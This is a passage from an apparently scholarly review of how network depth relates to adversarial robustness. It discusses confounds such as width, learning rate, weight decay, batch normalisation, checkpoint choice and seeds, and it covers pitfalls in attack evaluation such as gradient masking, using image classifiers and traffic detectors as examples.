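Each cell needs several training runs, but ten runs of all four designs would probably take less than half an hour, since no network in the 2026 study by elShehaby and Matrawy took much more than 37 seconds to train.

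Comparing two depths cannot reveal a peak between them, and Petty and colleagues and Huang, Lu and colleagues both found such a peak in their matched families. An intermediate depth is easy to add, since networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 42, 34 and 30 units, respectively, have 5,167, 5,101 and 5,191 parameters. The grid also confounds depth with width, because the deeper network in each row is narrower. Weight sharing could help separate the two. If all hidden layers after the first use the same weights, a network of width 64 has 9,281 parameters whether it has two hidden layers or twenty.

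### Shape, skip connections and receptive fields

Narrow layers can limit what a network can represent. In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) studied networks whose hidden layers are no wider than the input and never widen from one layer to the next. For certain activation functions, including leaky ReLU (a variant of ReLU), they proved that each class occupies a single connected region if the weight matrices have full rank, which trained ones almost always do. Any two inputs that the network assigns to the same class can then be joined by a path along which the label never changes.

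If a class consists of separate groups of inputs, any path the network uses to join them has to pass through inputs from another class, which an attacker may be able to use. Nguyen and colleagues showed this with rotated pictures of the digit 1. One class contained pictures tilted by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction, and the other contained nearly upright ones. Their trained network joined the two tilted groups by a path through pictures that looked nearly upright. For this reason, they doubt that a simple, low-capacity classifier is a good defence.

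In the worked example, widths of 27 and 64 are below the threshold of 78 inputs, and 186 and 1,918 are above it. The networks compared for depth within each row are therefore on the same side of the threshold, but those compared for size are on opposite sides. The theorem may not apply to the traffic detectors if they use ordinary ReLU, for which Nguyen and colleagues found a counterexample.

Deeper networks also tend to have skip connections, so comparing a shallow plain network with a deep residual one changes two things at once. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) isolated the effect of skip connections by comparing plain and residual networks with equal depth, width and parameter count. The residual networks were mostly more robust, with exceptions among the narrowest networks at 18 and 24 convolutional layers. In those cases, the residual networks reached zero training loss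 so quickly that their parameters stopped changing during the part of training when robustness usually improved most. A difference in how training went could therefore reverse the result even with architectures matched this closely.

In convolutional networks, depth also changes the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a single unit. Each 3×3 layer at full resolution widens it by two pixels, so after 16 such layers it spans 33 pixels, more than the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Halving the resolution doubles the amount each later layer adds. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) proposes using the receptive field and the image size to predict which layers will contribute nothing. According to *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022), a layer is unproductive if its input already has a receptive field as large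 as the image, and experiments have removed such layers without reducing accuracy.

These findings concern clean accuracy, but they also affect how to interpret depth experiments on images. Five extra layers may help on large photographs and barely help on small ones. Their effect also depends on whether they come before or after a reduction in resolution. An experimenter can limit the problem by keeping the number and position of these reductions the same in all networks, as Eigen and colleagues did.

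### Published models and what regression can repair

Comparing models that others have already trained, without these controls, can mislead. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes an example. Earlier papers had found that image transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other, were more robust than convolutional networks. But those papers had compared a transformer with about 86 million parameters to a convolutional network with about 25 million, and the training methods also differed.

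Bai and colleagues chose a transformer of about 22 million parameters instead and trained it and a convolutional network adversarially on ImageNet. The transformer still led under AutoAttack, with 35.50% robust accuracy to 26.41%. They then replaced the convolutional network's activation function, ReLU, with the transformer's smoother one, and its robust accuracy rose to 35.51%. This change closed a gap of nine points without altering the network's size. Differences of this kind could easily hide an effect of depth or be mistaken for one.

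Comparing models within one family helps isolate depth. When Su and colleagues did this for their 18 ImageNet classifiers, deeper models tended to be slightly more robust. But deeper models in a family usually have more parameters too, so this result shows the effect of adding layers, not the effect of depth at equal size.

Regression can adjust for differences that someone has recorded, such as extra training data, as long as the collection includes shallow and deep models both with and without them. With parameter count, the result depends on which other variables are in the equation. In a network of depth D and uniform width W, the parameter count N is roughly proportional to D·W² (for language models, Fahim and Karim use 12·D·W²). Suppose that robust accuracy R follows

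R = a + p·log₂D + q·log₂W

Replacing W by its value in terms of N and D gives

R = a′ + (p − q/2)·log₂D + (q/2)·log₂N

Suppose each doubling of depth at constant width raises robust accuracy by 2 points, and each doubling of width at constant depth raises it by 6. Doubling the depth at constant parameter count makes the layers narrower by a factor of √2, which removes 3 points, so robust accuracy falls by 1 point overall. A researcher who controls for width and one who controls for parameter count would correctly report opposite effects of depth from the same data.

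Regression also needs shallow and deep networks of similar size, and the traffic studies have none. Across the five networks of the 2025 study, depth and the logarithm of parameter count have a correlation of 0.98. The 2026 study also varied the number of input features, but this did not help much. Assuming one output, as before, every network in that study is smaller than every deeper one. For example, the largest network with four hidden layers has 148,097 parameters, and the smallest with five has 149,185. Any estimate of depth's effect at equal size would therefore depend on the assumed form of the equation, however many configurations there were.

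Controlling for clean accuracy can even create bias. Cinelli and colleagues describe the general case, in which the control variable is an effect of the treatment and shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome. Suppose that depth and careful training both raise clean accuracy, and that careful training also raises robustness but is not recorded. Among models with equal clean accuracy, the shallow ones will tend to have been trained more carefully. They will look more robust, and the regression will wrongly attribute this to their shallowness.

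### Removing layers from a trained network

Pruning removes layers from a trained network, which is then usually trained further (fine-tuned). The remaining layers keep their width, but they start with weights that were trained together with the removed layers. Pruning also removes the layers that seem least important, so the result is weak evidence about removing layers in general.

Jordao and Pedrini, in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed layers from a 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on clean images for 200 epochs. Its accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255 rose by 3.20 points, and its clean accuracy by 0.84. However, removing filters, which makes a network narrower but not shallower, raised accuracy under FGSM by 3.68 points. The benefit therefore doesn't seem specific to depth. It could come from the smaller size or from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning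 the unpruned network for another 200 epochs would help distinguish these explanations.

Jordao and Pedrini found that, without fine-tuning, they could not remove any single layer and gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. Even when they accepted a loss of up to one point, fewer than 20% of the layers could be removed with a gain in robustness. When they trained the network with fewer filters from scratch, the gain under FGSM was 1.64 or 3.64 points depending on the number of epochs, so the length of training mattered about as much as the pruning itself. Running the same test on a network with fewer layers would show whether a network designed to be shallow also has the advantage.

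Later work on layer pruning also reports gains in robustness. Besides the FGSM results in *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective*, *Layer Pruning with Consensus* (2024) found better robustness when several similarity measures, rather than one, were used to choose which layers to remove. Across pruning methods, the evidence is mixed. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes two studies in which pruning helped and two in which it hurt. Both favourable studies retrained the network after pruning, and neither reported results under PGD, so their gains may not hold against a stronger attack.

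## Which training differences can pass for an effect of depth?

Two networks of the same size can still differ in how well they were trained. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step, the batch size is the number of training inputs used for each step, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Most studies of depth use the same settings for all their networks, but settings that suit a network with five layers may not suit one with fifty.

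### One recipe, unequal training

*Depth Dependence of μP Learning Rates in ReLU MLPs* (Jelassi, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) calculates the largest learning rate a fully connected network can use before the first training step changes the units' summed inputs too much. This rate is proportional to L^(−3/2), where L is the number of layers of weights, so doubling L divides the rate by 2.8. Going from one hidden layer to five raises L from two to six, which would divide the rate by about five. The calculation assumes large networks and is only a rough guide for small ones.

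The best learning rate also falls with depth in convolutional networks. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026), the best rate on CIFAR-10 was roughly proportional to depth to the power −1.34 in plain networks and −1.44 in residual ones, so skip connections did not remove the dependence on depth. But those networks trained for only one epoch, and the shift may be smaller over longer training. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) compared final validation losses and found that the best rate was only slightly lower for a 66-layer residual network than for shallower ones, though it used different training algorithms.

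The starting weights matter too. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) could not train plain image networks deeper than 13 layers from the usual random starting weights without adding normalisation. In another of their experiments, some fully connected networks with 55 and 60 layers did not learn at all. A lower learning rate would have fixed this, but they kept the rate the same for consistency.

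A less extreme mismatch can change which network looks more robust. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained an 18-layer residual network and WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with several batch sizes, and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD:

| Batch size | Learning rate | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 | Lead of the deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | 53.58% | 56.60% | 3.02 |
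| 256 | 0.1 | 52.20% | 52.90% | 0.70 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 50.69% | 50.17% | −0.52 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 53.36% | 55.49% | 2.13 |

This comparison shows that a shared training recipe can favour one network, though it doesn't test depth alone because WRN-34-10 is also much wider. With a batch size of 512 and the usual learning rate, the shallower network is slightly ahead. Raising the rate in proportion to the batch size puts the deeper one ahead again. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this effect, since WRN-34-10 scores between 86.1% and 86.5% in all four rows.

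### Tuning each depth separately

Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, illustrates fair comparison with networks that have different numbers of hidden layers. It calls the learning rate a "nuisance" setting, which the experimenter has to tune separately for each number of layers. If the experimenter holds a setting fixed, the conclusion applies only to that value of the setting.

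Training every depth with the same recipe shows what happens when someone adds layers and changes nothing else, which may be what a practitioner wants to know. But if the recipe was tuned on a shallow network, the deeper networks are at a disadvantage. Tuning the recipe separately for each depth shows how robust each can get with a given amount of hyperparameter search.

Every depth needs the same search budget, measured in either trials or computing time. Equal trials give every depth the same chance of finding good settings, while equal computing time gives deeper networks fewer trials because each takes longer. The range of settings also matters. If the deepest network does best at the lowest learning rate tried, the range probably didn't extend low enough.

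The experimenter also has to decide what to tune for. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained an 18-layer residual network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at 15 learning rates. They tested it at ε = 8/255 with a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on other networks, and a query attack, which works by trial and error on the target's outputs. Four of the rates show the pattern:

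| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Someone who tuned for clean accuracy would choose a rate near 0.1, where the transfer attack always succeeds. Zimmer and Karame attribute the opposite trends to smoothness. A higher rate makes a network smoother. A smoother network takes a larger perturbation to fool, but it also resembles the smooth networks on which the attacker prepares the examples. If one shared rate is effectively high for the deep networks and low for the shallow ones, the deep networks could look worse under the transfer attack and better under the other, even if depth itself had no effect.

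Tuning for robustness takes a lot of computation when every trial involves adversarial training. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) used about 50,000 GPU hours on 19,208 configurations of three networks, each for a different image dataset. They trained most of the networks on clean images first and adversarially afterwards. Choosing the learning rate, momentum and batch size separately for the two phases reduced the best configuration's error under attack by 5% on average, compared with using the same values in both. That would lower an error of 50% to 47.5%, a bigger change than the gap of less than one point between the matched wide residual networks with 28 and 46 layers.

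For some individual configurations the reduction reached 43%. Mendes and colleagues did not vary depth, so they do not show whether deep networks gain more from such tuning than shallow ones. They did find that results from training with five or ten PGD steps correlated strongly with results from twenty, typically above 90%, so a search with fewer steps can find promising settings with less computation. Results from training with FGSM were a less reliable guide, with correlations as low as 53%.

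### How far training has gone

Networks trained for the same number of epochs can differ in how close they are to convergence. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks for 40 epochs without normalisation and 10 with it, because the networks without it took longer to converge. If they had stopped both at 10, they would have compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones.

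Clean accuracy can also level off before robustness does. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies this "delayed robustness" in residual networks and transformers, at a very small perturbation budget of 0.0025. It cites an earlier finding that weight decay, which keeps weights small, delays the improvement. If robustness improves later in deeper networks, stopping every network at the same epoch will make depth look harmful. Longer training may not help networks that fit the training data too quickly, as some narrow residual networks did in the comparison with plain ones.

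Galloway and colleagues' figures give some idea of how much the training schedule matters. An 8-layer network without normalisation had 52.9% accuracy under PGD after 150 epochs at a constant learning rate, and 55.6% with up to 350 epochs and two reductions in the rate. Its clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, to 89.3%. Readers need more than the number of epochs to judge whether networks of every depth had converged, and the final training loss would help.

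### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Pang and colleagues compared the recipes of 21 published adversarial training methods and found three different values in use: 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They then trained two networks of equal depth with each value:

| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, clean | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
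|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | 86.21% | 47.58% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 86.73% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 86.97% | 53.26% |

Doubling the width adds between 0.3 and 1.2 points of robust accuracy, while raising the weight decay from the lowest value to the highest adds almost six. Someone who trained the narrow network with a weight decay of 0.0005 and the wide one with 0.0002 would conclude that doubling the width lowers robust accuracy by three points. Someone who compares networks taken from different papers could make the same mistake about depth.

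Using the same weight decay at every depth doesn't fully solve the problem. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, making every weight 2% smaller reduces the output by about 10% if there are 5 layers and by 64% if there are 50. The highest-scoring class stays the same, but the same weight decay makes it harder for a deep network to give confident answers than for a shallow one. Batch normalisation cancels such changes of scale, so Pang and colleagues' result must have another cause. They observed that networks with weaker decay learned faster at first but overfitted earlier. Lowering the learning rate before overfitting began did not remove the advantage of a weight decay of 0.0005.

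Huang, Wang and colleagues found that removing blocks from the last stage of WRN-34-10 improves robustness, but they trained all 125 depth configurations with a weight decay of 0.0002. The smaller networks may have done well partly because that value was too low for the larger ones. The two widths in the table gained about equally from stronger decay, which is some evidence against this explanation, but only repeating the depth experiment at 0.0005 could settle it.

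### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's summed input using the mean and standard deviation over the current batch. It makes deep networks much easier to train, so deep networks usually have it and shallow ones may not. Galloway and colleagues trained VGG networks, which have no skip connections, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with and without it. They attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.03 standard deviations of the pixel values:

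| Layers | Robust accuracy without batch normalisation | Robust accuracy with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| 11 | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| 13 | 40.3% | 28.5% |
| 16 | could not be trained | 28.9% |
| 19 | could not be trained | 30.0% |

The 8-layer network without normalisation and the 16-layer network with it differ by almost 27 points. Judging by the first row, normalisation accounts for 15 of these. The normalised networks here also had a higher initial learning rate, but that does not explain the loss, because the 8-layer network still lost 17 points with normalisation in a separate test at equal rates.

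Within each column, the networks still differ by depth, but nearly all of the drop in robustness occurs between 11 and 13 layers. With normalisation, the 19-layer network does slightly better than the 13-layer one. In Galloway and colleagues' fully connected networks on MNIST without normalisation, robustness increased with depth.

They found a similar loss of accuracy in ready-made ImageNet networks of 11 to 19 layers, counting a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five. At each depth, the normalised version was 8.5 to 11 points less accurate under PGD. Going from 11 to 19 layers lowered that accuracy by 2.9 points without normalisation and 1.6 points with it.

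Researchers disagree about the cause of this harm. Galloway and colleagues argue that normalisation discards information about how far apart inputs are, and that stacking many such layers makes this worse. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the harm to the means and standard deviations that the network estimates during training, which fit adversarial inputs poorly, and proposes a modified form of normalisation. If Galloway and colleagues are right, the harm should grow with the number of normalised layers, and deeper networks would be at a disadvantage even in a comparison where every network uses batch normalisation. In their CIFAR-10 results, however, the loss does not grow steadily with depth. It is 15.0, 9.9 and 11.8 points at 8, 11 and 13 layers.

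### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Training for a long time and testing the final network is usually safe with standard training, but often not with adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that accuracy under attack peaks on test images soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. Test error under attack rose from a low of 43.2% to 51.4% at the end of training on CIFAR-10, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet.

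The result of a comparison therefore depends on the checkpoint, the saved version of the network that the researchers test. Huang, Wang and colleagues report two checkpoints for each network, the last one and the one with the best accuracy under twenty-step PGD. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Network | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint | Difference |
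|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 46.06% | 49.18% | 3.12 |
| WRN-34-R | 46.75% | 50.03% | 3.28 |
| Advantage of WRN-34-R | 0.69 | 0.85 | |

WRN-34-R is a redesigned network with wider early stages and a narrower last stage. It has 34 layers and about 67 million parameters, as does WRN-34-12, so its advantage of less than one point over that network comes from how the width is distributed. The choice of checkpoint changes the result by more than three points. Comparing the last checkpoint of WRN-34-R with the best one of WRN-34-12 would make the redesign look 2.4 points worse, while comparing its best checkpoint with the last one of WRN-34-12 would make it look 4.0 points better. A real effect of depth could easily be smaller than the error from mismatched checkpoints.

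Using the same rule for every network prevents this mismatch, but networks can also overfit by different amounts. Huang, Wang and colleagues took a network from an automated architecture search and narrowed its last stage, which reduced it from 6.6 to 2.5 million parameters. Under twenty-step PGD, the smaller version led by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but by only 0.8 at the best. Most of its advantage at the end of training came from overfitting less. (The AutoAttack figures are no help here, because the paper prints the same pair for the smaller network as for a different architecture, probably by mistake.)

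Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on test images makes the result too optimistic. Rice and colleagues avoided this by choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 images set aside from the training set. The resulting error was 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% they got by choosing on the test set.

More training data can also remove most of the problem. When Huang, Wang and colleagues added 500,000 images and used a method designed for such data, the two checkpoints of each network differed by less than 0.1 points, and WRN-34-R still led by 0.6 points. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which used 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training, and stopping too soon left the network undertrained. Always stopping early would therefore be wrong for that kind of training.

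### Random seeds

The random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training images, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds give different networks. Huang, Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments with different seeds and found that, for five large residual designs on two datasets, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.4 points and often below 0.2.

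If the standard deviation between runs of the same network is 0.3 points, the difference between single runs of two networks has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. Gaps of up to 0.8 points can then easily be luck. WRN-34-R's lead is about that size, but it also appears with other training methods, which makes luck less likely. With five runs per network, the limit falls to just under 0.4 points.

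Robust accuracy can vary more between runs with standard training. Galloway and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 10% for an 8-layer network with batch normalisation on photographs of house numbers, with a standard error of 1 point over five seeds. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points across runs.

Some training runs fail completely. With one of ten seeds, the 13-layer CIFAR-10 network without normalisation did no better than chance on its training images, and Galloway and colleagues reported the first three successful runs. Excluding failed runs is reasonable for measuring the robustness of a working network, but if failures become more common with depth, it means comparing typical shallow networks with a selected group of deep ones. Selection also affects tuned networks, because the best of many trials owes part of its result to luck. Retraining with the winning settings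 and new seeds corrects for this.

### Matching on clean accuracy

One possible remedy for some of these problems is to compare only networks with equal clean accuracy, either by stopping the more accurate network early or by selecting trained networks that happen to match. Any remaining difference in robust accuracy must then come from the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. Matching is useful when one network is plainly undertrained, as the MNIST networks in the 2025 study by elShehaby and Matrawy seem to be.

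Matching networks on clean accuracy does not show that their training was equally good in other respects. In Pang and colleagues' weight decay experiment, the three versions of WRN-34-10 have clean accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but robust accuracies almost 6 points apart. The last and best checkpoints of WRN-34-12 also differ by only 0.5 points in clean accuracy but by 3.1 points under AutoAttack. Matching achieves almost nothing for the traffic detectors, because all of them are nearly perfect on unaltered traffic.

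Early stopping can create a difference in robustness that looks like an effect of depth. Suppose a deep network reaches the shallow one's final clean accuracy halfway through training. Stopping it there could make depth look harmful if its robustness would have improved later, or protective if further training would have caused robust overfitting.

Reporting clean accuracy and stability separately for fully trained networks avoids this. Huang, Wang and colleagues define stability as the share of inputs whose prediction the attack cannot change, whether or not that prediction is correct. A much narrower version of their network was more stable but less accurate on clean images, and its robust accuracy was lower overall.

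### What a paper has to report

For readers to check a comparison of depths, they need the following for every network:

- the layer widths, normalisation and method of setting the starting weights
- the training algorithm, learning rate and its schedule, batch size, weight decay and number of epochs, plus the attack and budget for adversarial training
- the settings the researchers tried, the number of trials at each depth, and the measure and data they used to choose among them
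- the final training loss, and clean and robust accuracy over the course of training
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and whether it used test data
- the result of every seed, including failed runs

Huang, Wang and colleagues describe most of their training recipe and have released their code and trained weights, so others can repeat their experiment with stronger weight decay. The 2025 traffic study leaves out most of its recipe, so readers cannot tell whether the five-layer detector failed because it was deep or because the recipe did not suit it.

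## Could the attack itself produce the difference?

Even if two networks of different depth are equally robust, a study can report that one is safer if the attack it uses works better on the other. Attacks can only overestimate robustness, because a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example, while a successful one produces an example that anyone can check. In the 2025 traffic study, the five-layer detector's recall of zero at ε = 0.1 is therefore a real failure, but the one-layer detector's recall of 70% is only an upper limit, and a stronger attack could lower it and narrow the gap.

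### How an attack loses its gradient

FGSM and PGD need a gradient that leads towards an adversarial example. In a model with gradient masking, the gradient is missing, too small or too noisy to do this. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), it is easy to build such a model by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masking. Its new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

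One cause is a very confident output. A detector with a single output usually converts its final score z, the logit, into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, if a malicious flow has one feature, x = 0.05, and the network's logit is z = 400x, then the logit is 20 and the predicted probability that the flow is malicious is almost 1. The label changes once x falls below 0. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can choose any x from −0.05 to 0.15, and the network mislabels a quarter of that range.

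The gradient of the loss, −log p, is (p − 1) · 400, or about −0.0000008. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic even this value would be enough. But computers usually store such numbers in 32 bits, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994. So p rounds to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and FGSM does not change x.

| Logit | Arithmetic | Probability | Gradient | x after FGSM | Label after FGSM |
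|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400x | exact | 0.999999998 | −0.0000008 | −0.05 | wrong |
| 400x | 32-bit | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | correct |
| 40x | 32-bit | 0.881 | −4.8 | −0.05 | wrong |

The networks in all three rows have the same decision boundary, so they are equally vulnerable, although the one in the middle row looks robust. This false appearance of robustness starts at a logit of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic.

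The same thing happens with more than two classes. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change its predictions. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

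Rounding can distort the gradient before it reaches zero. In Yu, Xu and colleagues' *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the bound on the rounding error stays fixed while the gradient shrinks with 1 − p_y, so the relative error can grow. Some gradient entries may then get the wrong sign, so the attack moves those features in the wrong direction.

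Inactive ReLU units also remove gradients, even in exact arithmetic, because a ReLU unit's output and derivative are both zero for any negative input. Suppose a network's logit is z = 2 − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.3), with x = 0.25 and ε = 0.3. The unit is inactive at x, so the gradient is zero, and FGSM and BIM, which both start at x, do not move. However, an input of 0.55, which is within ε of x, gives a logit of −0.5 and the wrong label. PGD starts at a random point within ε of x and succeeds if that point is above 0.3, which happens 42% of the time. With ten random starts, at least one succeeds 99.5% of the time.

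Depth can also cause masking, because the gradient at the input is a product with one factor per layer. Over 50 layers, halving the gradient at each layer shrinks it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, while multiplying it by 1.5 at each layer enlarges it by a factor of about 600 million. Uniform shrinking doesn't affect a sign-based attack until the numbers become too small to store. An exploding gradient is a problem if its direction changes over distances much shorter than the attack's step. Athalye and colleagues found vanishing and exploding gradients mainly in defences that feed a network's output back into it many times, which amounts to an extremely deep network. Five hidden layers alone are unlikely to make the gradient vanish or explode, but the gradient is also multiplied by 1 − p, which is small when the output is confident.

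### Masking can favour either depth

Deep networks may become overconfident more easily, because scaling all the weights changes their output more, as in the weight decay example. If the deeper network saturates first, the attack will stall on it more often and depth will look protective. This could explain why resistance increased with depth in the malware study by Stokes and colleagues, where the attack chose features by their influence on the output.

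Masking can also favour the shallow network. If a shared training recipe suits the shallow network better, that network may end up with the larger logits. The attack on it would then stall, and depth would look harmful.

Even without masking, FGSM only roughly approximates the worst-case perturbation for a nonlinear network. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, and it may get worse faster in deeper networks, whose gradients pass through more nonlinear layers. That would explain why the deeper networks in the 2025 MNIST experiment looked weaker at small ε and stronger at large ε. Running PGD on the same networks would test this explanation.

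### The advantage of ReLU in the traffic study

In their 2026 study, elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the lower attack success rate (ASR) of ReLU networks to gradient masking, which they treat as a natural defence. Masking makes adversarial examples harder to find for an attacker who follows gradients, but it doesn't remove them. If this explanation is right, the ranking of ReLU above ELU and Tanh reflects how well three gradient attacks work against each function, and it could change under an attack that needs no gradient. The ASR reported for the recommended shallow network would also be too low.

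Gradient masking matters most for the comparison with adversarially trained deep networks. If ReLU masks gradients, it weakened the attack on the shallow network but not on the deep ones with ELU or Tanh. The comparison with deep ReLU networks is fairer because both use the same activation function.

The explanation may also be wrong. In a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, inactive units remove the whole gradient only if all 64 are inactive at once. Tanh can shrink gradients too, since its derivative is only 0.00018 at an input of 5. ReLU networks may actually be more robust on this data. FGSM, BIM and PGD cannot settle the question, because all three follow the gradient of the same network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends combining different kinds of attack rather than near-duplicates such as BIM and PGD.

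Masking by inactive ReLU units cannot fully explain the study's depth trend, because ASR also rose with depth in the ELU and Tanh networks. The many-step attacks generally succeeded more often than FGSM, and ASR rose with ε, which are both evidence against severe masking. If saturated outputs hid some adversarial examples in the deep networks, the true effect of depth would be larger than reported.

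### Checking the attack

The most direct remedy for saturation is to attack the logits themselves. A margin loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class:

max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

The gradient of the margin loss has no factor that vanishes as confidence grows. In the sigmoid example the corresponding loss is −z, whose gradient is −400 however confident the network is. Croce and Hein's version also divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. This version needs at least three classes, and its targeted form in AutoAttack needs four. Anyone testing a two-class traffic detector therefore has to use the plain margin loss or rescale the logits.

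Yu and colleagues compared losses on published CIFAR-10 models, using 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Four of their models show how much the choice of attack can matter:

| Training method | Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | ResNet-18 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 39.77% |
| Improved data augmentation | WRN-106-16 | 67.57% | 65.55% | 64.58% |
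| MMA training | WRN-28-10 | 47.69% | 48.66% | 39.76% |
| YOPO | WRN-34-10 | 46.05% | 47.02% | 44.83% |

The 18-layer network leads the 106-layer one by almost 12 points under PGD with cross-entropy but trails it by almost 25 under AutoAttack. The 28-layer network leads the 34-layer one by 1.6 points under the same PGD attack but trails it by 5.1 under AutoAttack. These networks differ in much more than depth, but someone who collected published PGD results could easily conclude that shallow networks are safer. Switching to the margin loss reveals the misleading lead in the first pair but not in the second, so changing the loss is not a sufficient check.

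For the other 11 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues tested at this budget, PGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points relative to AutoAttack. These errors may largely cancel when comparing networks trained the same way. For example, a 70-layer network with the same width and augmentation method as the 106-layer one trails it by 0.30 points under PGD and 0.38 under AutoAttack.

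Athalye and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommend several other checks. If the attack works properly, the results should look like this:

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | ASR hardly changes |
| Use ten or more random starts | ASR hardly changes |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It succeeds less often than PGD, and on very few inputs where PGD failed |
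| Transfer adversarial examples from a similar network | They succeed less often than a direct attack |
| Try 100,000 random points in the ε-ball | They reveal no adversarial examples where PGD failed |
| Raise ε far beyond the usual budget | ASR reaches 100% |

The last check works because an attacker with no limit can replace a malicious flow's features with those of a benign one. If ASR levels off below 100% at very large budgets, the attack is failing. The 2026 traffic study uses budgets only up to half a standard deviation, which is too small for this check.

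Passing these checks does not rule out masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers treat the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking don't show them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another sign, a large difference between two reasonable one-step attacks. Such a difference suggests that the gradient at the input is a poor guide to where adversarial examples lie.

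AutoAttack covers several of the checks at once. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for 13 of them it found robust accuracy more than 10 points below the reported figure. It is especially useful for comparing depths because users don't have to choose a step size, and their choice might suit one depth better than another. Its version of PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. It halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.

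With ordinary PGD, every network should get as many steps as the one that needs the most. If 20 steps are enough for the shallow network but the deep one needs 200, both should get 200. It is also better to use several attacks and count an input as robust only if all of them fail on it. Using only the most successful attack for each network misses inputs on which only the other attacks succeed.

### One budget can hide a reversal

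Even a perfect attack gives only one robust accuracy for each budget. Let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an input, with r = 0 for inputs it gets wrong from the start. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of inputs with r > ε. Suppose that network A has r = 0.02 for half of its inputs and r = 0.20 for the other half, while network B has r = 0.10 for all of them:

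| Budget ε | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

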